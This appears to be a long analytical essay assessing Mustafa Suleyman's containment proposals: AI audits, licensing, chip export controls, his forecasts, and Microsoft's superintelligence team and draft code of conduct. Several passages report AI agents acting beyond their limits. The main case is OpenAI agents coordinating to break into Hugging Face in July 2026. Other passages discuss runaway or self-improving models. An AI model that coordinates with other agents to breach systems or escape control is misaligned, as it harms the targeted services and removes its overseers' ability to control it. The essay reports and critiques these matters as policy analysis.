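Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that academics would be a risky choice of auditor, because a young researcher who had seen inside one company might soon take a job at a competitor. He preferred professional security testers, who have a commercial reason to keep secrets but can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard. The accord allows for such testers, but its auditors work for the companies they inspect. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which is partly why the law requires companies to open their books and punishes auditors who help to falsify them. An AI auditor under the accord can tell the board that a model is dangerous, but only the company can decide to stop it.

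### Licensing and market access

Suleyman told Axios that companies would be "welcoming government in" once their models were a hundred times larger than the leading ones of 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection would train models of that size within eighteen months. By his reckoning, the time for licensing came in early 2025, but the United States still has no law requiring a licence to release an AI model.

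The United States has a less formal arrangement. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials finished a framework for the reviews by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies left out of the briefing might struggle to decide whether to take part. In September a coalition of advocacy groups objected to the secrecy (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

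The reviews are voluntary, but the government can also compel companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the legal publication Lawfare described the outcome as licensing in practice.

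For nineteen days, then, a government shut down an AI technology that was already in use, which Suleyman had called nearly impossible. It could do so because Anthropic, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, still controlled the copies. The episode also shows how a remedy for catastrophe can lead towards dystopia. If a government can withdraw a model without publishing its criteria, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it acted because the model was dangerous or because the company was out of favour.

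The European Union has a more open version of the same power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). These rules bind companies, which can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. But the Commission cannot stop a model elsewhere, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts a company's internal tests outside its authority. Suleyman's definition of containment covers development as well as use, so the EU's power meets about half of it.

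### Chip controls

Advanced chips are the best choke point. Nvidia designs most of the chips for AI, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. The United States began restricting sales of the best chips to China in October 2022, which Suleyman described to 80,000 Hours as "a declaration of economic war". He guessed that having to use the weaker chips Nvidia still sold there slowed Chinese companies by only 30 to 50 per cent, because the companies could link more of them together. He expected the United States to deny China Nvidia's next generation of chips too, and thought that would slow the companies much more.

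The controls bind exporters, and China's largest data centres remain far behind America's. But the US government can loosen the controls as easily as it can tighten them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much better chip than those previously allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The government then tightened the controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown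 threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

That would be a real delay. It might also slow the spread of abilities that nobody can withdraw once they are released, because Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models. But chip controls cannot switch off a model that already exists, and these controls slow only America's rival. Suleyman told Axios that governments could apply the same thinking at home to limit who develops the most powerful AI, which the United States hasn't tried. Delay is also useful only if people use the extra time. *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, lists not relying too much on delay as the tenth step.

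### Are the steps too vague, and would they favour big companies?

In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They contrast making AI safe worldwide with the Apollo programme. Landing on the Moon was very hard, but everyone could agree on what counted as success. They think making AI safe is more like ending poverty, where people disagree about the goal as well as the means. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere.

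Suleyman concedes much of this. Mitcham and Fuchs quote his admission that there is "no functional 'we'" to carry out such plans, and his reply, "let's build one". When a critic compared restricting open models to trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands, he told 80,000 Hours that the comparison was "absolutely spot on", but that people had to have the conversation anyway. This is a fair defence of trying, but it doesn't make his list more precise. The events of 2026 are a better answer on some points, since audits, market restrictions and chip controls now exist in some form. They don't help with the treaty or the mass movement, and nobody has worked out how the steps would fit together.

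The other objection is that licences protect the companies that already dominate. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors and survive months of delay, while a small one may not be able to. Suleyman accepted that it looked bad to call for limits on open models after raising a large sum to build closed ones. He told 80,000 Hours that it was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but that he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin, who had no AI company of his own, said he agreed.

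A more practical reply from lawmakers is to exempt small companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies much of the burden, but companies that helped write the rules still have that advantage.

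Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and is a vice-chair of the White House task force that agreed the December deadlines. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law so that they can agree on limits to development. His suspicion is reasonable, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look much like a cartel. It is also an argument for public licensing, since a government could impose the same limits on every company without a private deal between them.

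## Does his own work fit his warning?

Suleyman's conflict of interest went beyond open models. His book recommends audits and choke points to gain time, but while he promoted it, his company Inflection was building one of the world's largest computing clusters for training AI. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running and would have 22,000 by December 2023. Rob Wiblin raised an objection that many listeners had sent in, that Suleyman was speeding up the race towards the capabilities he feared.

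### His reply in 2023

Suleyman said his work didn't conflict with his warning. He thought the main danger came from powerful models spreading to many people, so training a larger one inside a company did no harm in itself. He also thought other people would build these models whatever he did, because states, companies and open-source developers all had strong reasons to. Taking part also gave him influence, as when Inflection became one of seven companies to sign voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. And he believed that anyone who wasn't building the latest models would be a couple of years behind in learning to control them.

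The claim that the technology is coming anyway is probably true, but it leaves open how fast. A company that raises more than a billion dollars competes with its rivals for chips and researchers, and gives them another reason to hurry. Wiblin suggested on Suleyman's behalf that the rivals weren't watching Inflection closely enough to change their plans, which is plausible for a firm of forty people. But every AI company can make this argument, and if they all do, the race continues and none of them feels responsible for it.

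The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks. Suleyman can run an AI company and want stricter rules for all of them, just as a factory owner can campaign for a pollution tax without shutting the factory while competitors stay open. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the threats in his book were for governments to address. This defence works as long as he supports rules that would burden his own company.

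He based his claim to be adding little to the danger partly on what he had chosen not to build. Inflection was not working on autonomy or on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system rewrites its own code or retrains itself, and he said he would step back from both when necessary. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, did not write code. "We're not an AGI company", he said, referring to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), and he added that Inflection wasn't trying to build a superintelligence either.

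### What would show that taking part helps?

Good intentions are weak evidence, since the heads of most leading AI companies profess them. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up something valuable for safety and its rivals then doing the same, in ways outsiders could check. Evidence that his arrival had made competitors spend more or release models sooner would count against him. Nobody can know how the past few years would have gone without him, so any verdict has to be tentative.

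His main example is the White House commitments. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Inflection had "pushed all the other companies" to make them. But the others included Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had their own reasons to please the White House and might well have signed without him. Microsoft (2023) promised in its version that independent experts would test any new, highly capable models it trained itself before their release. Suleyman now runs the group that trains such models, so he can show that the promise meant something. A public account of who tested each model, what they found and what Microsoft changed as a result would be good evidence for his side. The promise commits Microsoft only to sharing a summary with "key stakeholders".

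His years at DeepMind are less encouraging. He and his co-founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the company's sale to Google. He then spent two years helping to set up a nine-member outside board for Google, which fell apart within about a week in 2019 after protests over the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The collapse alarmed Google's parent company, Alphabet, which dropped a plan to turn DeepMind into a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. "Naturally, power doesn't want that", Suleyman told 80,000 Hours about outside oversight. He deserves credit for trying, but he and his co-founders achieved little, even though Google badly wanted their company and they had more bargaining power than most insiders get, so the episode supports his case for regulation better than his case for working inside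 AI companies.

In September 2023 he told Axios that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of the old social media companies. As evidence he said they had all set up public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a social purpose against profit. Inflection was one of these corporations, and in March 2024 he left it for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, taking most of the staff with him.

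### How his forecasts turned out

Whether it was reasonable to keep building AI in 2023 depended on how soon the dangers would arrive, and Suleyman made several predictions about that. The best known concerns his "modern Turing test". Alan Turing's original test judged whether a machine could talk like a person. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed judging AI by what it can do. An AI would get $100,000 and be told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, though a person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. He called AI that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI.

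In that July 2023 article, he wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away". He told 80,000 Hours that it was plausible within two years "with minor human oversight", and stressed that condition.

The two years passed without any well-known success. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Suleyman had already become more cautious. In an October 2024 talk, recorded in Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*, he said AI actions would have to work about 99 per cent of the time and were still "a few years away" from that. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft's shopping agent was still experimental and could buy the wrong thing.

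The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, since "as little as two years" gives only an earliest date, but anyone who planned around it would have prepared too early. He was right about the direction of AI progress. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports him saying in September 2026 that models could now write flawless code and breach computer systems. The test is also a poor measure of ability. Hardly any human traders could multiply their money tenfold in a few months, so a capable AI might well fail, and a less capable one might pass through luck or fraud.

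In the same article, Suleyman called for a conversation and, "likely, a pause" before anyone put such a system to work. Companies released AI agents without pausing. Microsoft AI's *Discover and build with the latest MAI models* advertises an "agentic" coding model, and in December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg it was "highly likely" that people would be using an autonomous agent to buy Christmas presents a year later. A shopping agent that asks permission before each step is far weaker than the system he had described, so he hasn't clearly broken his own rule. But the industry is approaching that system in small steps, with no obvious place to stop.

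Suleyman's remark to Axios that AI was doing no "real harm at this stage" was too sweeping even in 2023. A month earlier, newspapers had reported that Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after facial recognition software wrongly matched her face. Suleyman was talking about chatbots, though, which he said could produce alarming text but "can't actually do much". His remark was fair if applied only to the chatbots of 2023 and the large-scale harms in his book. In December 2025 he was more careful, telling Bloomberg that he saw no "large-scale mass harm". He also saw no indication that AI systems were improving themselves or "operating autonomously".

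The statement about autonomy looked doubtful seven months later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, over several days in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated among themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suleyman called it "a warning shot", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The hack did not cause mass harm, but it is hard to describe as anything other than autonomous.

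The incident also bears on his view that a slowdown might not be necessary for about ten years. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence of a runaway model on the way and stood by "a decade timeframe". He used ten years to mean the medium term, which he said he could not predict more precisely, and he saw a "nontrivial" chance of some kind of existential threat within that time. He said autonomy and self-improvement would bring the danger closer. In the short run, he worried more about misuse by people. He thought that stories of a model getting "out of the box" relied on the wrong metaphor and distracted people.

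Other people had already called for a slowdown when Suleyman said this. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technology risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were arguing for a slowdown themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan to slow AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk agreed with him, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Suleyman told Herrera it was time for leading companies to coordinate on safety. These calls don't prove that a slowdown is necessary. The industry was split, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported, and President Trump called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated.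 Suleyman himself dismissed an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity as "not really a helpful frame".

Even so, by his own criteria the timetable should have shortened. In 2023 he rightly picked out autonomy as a warning sign, but in December 2025 he still expected it to emerge in five years, "maybe 10".

His less noticed forecast about open-source models may matter more for his argument. He told 80,000 Hours he was "pretty confident" that they would stay two to three years behind the best models for at least five years, but by late 2026 the gap was only months. He had said that training a powerful model in private was safe because the danger lay in proliferation. If abilities spread to everyone within months, private training is a much weaker safeguard than he supposed.

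### From Inflection to humanist superintelligence

Suleyman had defended his work to Wiblin partly by saying that Inflection had decided not to build AGI or superintelligence. He gave up that limit at Microsoft. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing either one independently until the two firms revised the deal in the autumn of 2025. The restriction was never a safety measure, and within weeks of the revision he announced a superintelligence team, with himself in charge.

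He also changed how he talked about AI. In 2023 he told Axios that people should treat it like a "regular invention". By the October 2024 talk he was comparing it to a "new digital species", because he thought the comparison "frames the question of containment in the correct way".

He calls his new aim "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, describes very advanced AI that works in the service of people, stays "within limits", and tends to focus on particular fields such as medicine. It rejects an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". The following month Suleyman told Bloomberg that containment and alignment (making an AI system act as people intend) were "red lines". He said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain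 safe.

This is a stronger promise than most companies make, since it covers development as well as release. Its strength depends largely on who decides that a system might run away, and what would count as proof. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) partly answers this by setting out how the company assesses and tests for certain high-risk capabilities. But because the company does the assessing, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Microsoft had kept the promise or had never judged that a system might run away.

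Critics also see marketing in the phrase "humanist superintelligence", which Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* calls a slogan for the company's AI ambitions. Suleyman used the phrase at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026 while launching seven models, including its first reasoning model and one for coding, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. None of those models is a superintelligence, and a company can use a phrase to sell products and still mean it. The phrase would be easier to take as a constraint if Microsoft could point to a product it had delayed or abandoned because of it.

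### The draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a more specific document, a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) gives its length as 37 pages. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. BNN Bloomberg reports that Microsoft had worked on the draft for five or six months, so the work began before the break-in at Hugging Face.

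The rule about failing is useful, because an agent that treats every obstacle as part of the task can do a lot of damage while pursuing a harmless goal. But Microsoft had not yet used the code in training. It invited six weeks of public comment and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then the code is a statement of intent, and even afterwards a model may not follow the rules it was trained on. Publishing the rules still lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what Microsoft said it wanted.

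Making a model controllable does not settle who controls it. The code sets out a chain of command with Microsoft near the top. Bloomberg's Mishal Husain asked Suleyman how much confidence people could have in such controls, citing a 2025 case in which Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that they might be serving mass surveillance. Suleyman agreed that it was hard, and said the company could only audit its systems and, as quickly as possible, remove customers who broke its terms. A model that always accepts shutdown would not have prevented this, because the problem was what the customer wanted.

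### Has "containment" narrowed?

The meaning of "containment" has narrowed a great deal in Suleyman's own work. In *The Coming Wave*, it means a society's power over a technology, whoever makes it, while in the 2025 pledge it means one developer's duty to keep its own system under control or stop building it. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes a passage from the draft code that still refers to "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligence, but the code's rules concern how Microsoft's models should behave.

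His job explains some of that. As the head of an AI group, he can train models to accept shutdown but can't sign a treaty, and technical safety was always the first of his ten steps. He hasn't dropped the wider programme either. He told Bloomberg that he still wanted an AI equivalent of the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system, though he saw no need for "emergency regulation" and welcomed the European Union's moves to scale back parts of its AI Act.

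The larger change is in the danger he works on. In 2023 he called proliferation the primary threat and thought runaway models were a distraction. The draft code is mostly about runaway models, and it does nothing to stop someone misusing another company's open-weight model. Runaway models are a sensible thing for a developer to work on after the events of July 2026, but this focus leaves the central problem of his book to other people.

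The bluntest recent call for containment in the old sense came from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, even though he rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity. Dellinger (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*, quotes him as saying that "we have to shut the labs down" if the companies can't contain their models. Huang, who sells those companies their chips, was challenging them more than proposing a policy.

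Suleyman asked for less, telling Herrera that coordination meant disclosing to "responsible third parties" how capable each company's models are. He wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact, and the company did not sign the White House accord two weeks later. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argues that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, much as one would expect from Suleyman's book.

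Amodei had gone further and promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same terms as employees. Suleyman replied that companies had discussed this for years and that several obstacles remained, such as finding a neutral party and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. The obstacles are real, but OpenAI overcame some of them when it let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Microsoft could offer similar access before it releases the first models trained under its code. It would give up some secrecy and perhaps some time, but Suleyman would have better evidence for his case for taking part than any he has been able to cite so far.
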